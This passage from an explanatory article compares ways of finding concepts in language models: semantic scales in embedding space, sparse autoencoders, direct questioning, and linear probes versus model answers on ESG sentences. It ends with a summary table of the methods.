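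These scales overlap a great deal. In the smaller Llama model, three directions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among all 32 scales, compared with about 9% if the scales were perpendicular. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved words along one scale, the model's ratings on the other scales changed too, and they changed more for scales that pointed in similar directions. A word's position between "soft" and "hard" may therefore partly reflect how kind or cruel it seems. Whitening the vectors in E removes the overlap, but when Kozlowski and colleagues did this, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

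### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far, apart from browsing neighbours, start from a concept the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. This network learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of just a few of them. The researcher then reads the texts in which a direction has a large weight and tries to name what they have in common.

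Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, but they are a poor way to test a particular concept, because there may be no single direction that matches it. Abdelwahab and colleagues also object that each autoencoder needs more than a billion training examples and that a new model needs a new autoencoder. An embedding matrix might have only 50,000 rows, so clustering them, as Grindrod and Grindrod did, is a more practical way to explore E without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change from one training run to the next.

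### Asking the model directly

The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether Boston is a city. This also works for Ouagadougou, which has no row of its own, and for " Reading", because the prompt can specify the meaning. It is the best way to find out whether the model can apply a concept, but it can't show whether the information is in E. Later layers may supply the information when the model answers correctly, and the model may answer wrongly even when the information is in E, as GPT-J did when asked about the letters in a token.

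Hazenoot and colleagues compared linear probes with direct questions, using sentences that experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance content. The sentences came from company reports and news articles. For each of four models and each of the three topics, they trained a probe on the hidden states of 1,000 sentences and tested it on 500 others. They also asked the model a yes-or-no question about each test sentence.

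The probe was more accurate than the model's answers in all 12 cases, by 6.1 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. But the probe also had 1,000 labels to learn how these particular experts classified borderline cases, while the model had only a definition. With 100 labels, the probe could match the accuracy of the model's answers in eight of the 12 cases, and with 250 it could do so in 11.

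They also tested the recursive feature machine, a more elaborate way of finding a concept's direction. It trains a nonlinear predictor and extracts the directions in which the predictions change most. The linear probe was more accurate than the first of these directions in all 12 cases, by 4.3 points on average, but took longer to run (a median of 43 minutes, compared with 12). For governance, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each sentence was nearly as accurate as the best probe (85.6%, compared with 86.4%). On the other two topics, it was about six points worse. Classifiers fine-tuned for each topic were 0.6 to 3.3 points better than the best probes.

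### The methods side by side

| Method | One example | Information available | Main risk of leakage | Cost | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of E | A token | The token's row | Other forms of the word in training | A few hundred labels, little computing | A linear probe can read the concept from token vectors |
| Hidden-state probe | A word or text in context | The token and its context | The same words or near-copies of a text in training | Running the model on every text | A probe can read the concept at that layer |
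| Conditional probe | A word in context | The token vector and the hidden state | As for hidden states | Two probes with twice as many inputs | The layer adds readable information to the token vectors |
| MLP probe of E | A token | The token's row, including nonlinear patterns | As for a linear probe | More labels and more tuning | A flexible function can compute the concept from token vectors |
| Description length | A labelled token, sent in a block | The same as for the probe it uses | Forms of one word in different blocks | Retraining after every block | The probe can learn the concept from few examples |
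| Nearest neighbours | A token and the rows closest to it | Overall similarity | Other forms of the word in the list | No training | Tokens with the concept tend to be similar |
| Line between opposites | A word with a human rating | Its position along one line | Testing on words that define the line | About 20 defining words, plus ratings | The order of words along the line matches people's judgments |
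| Sparse autoencoder | A hidden state | Patterns that recur across many texts | Choosing a feature and testing it on the same texts | Over a billion examples per autoencoder | A recurring direction matches the concept |
| Asking the model | A question | Everything the model can use | Hints in the prompt, or wording chosen on test questions | One model run per question, no training labels | The model can apply the concept when asked |
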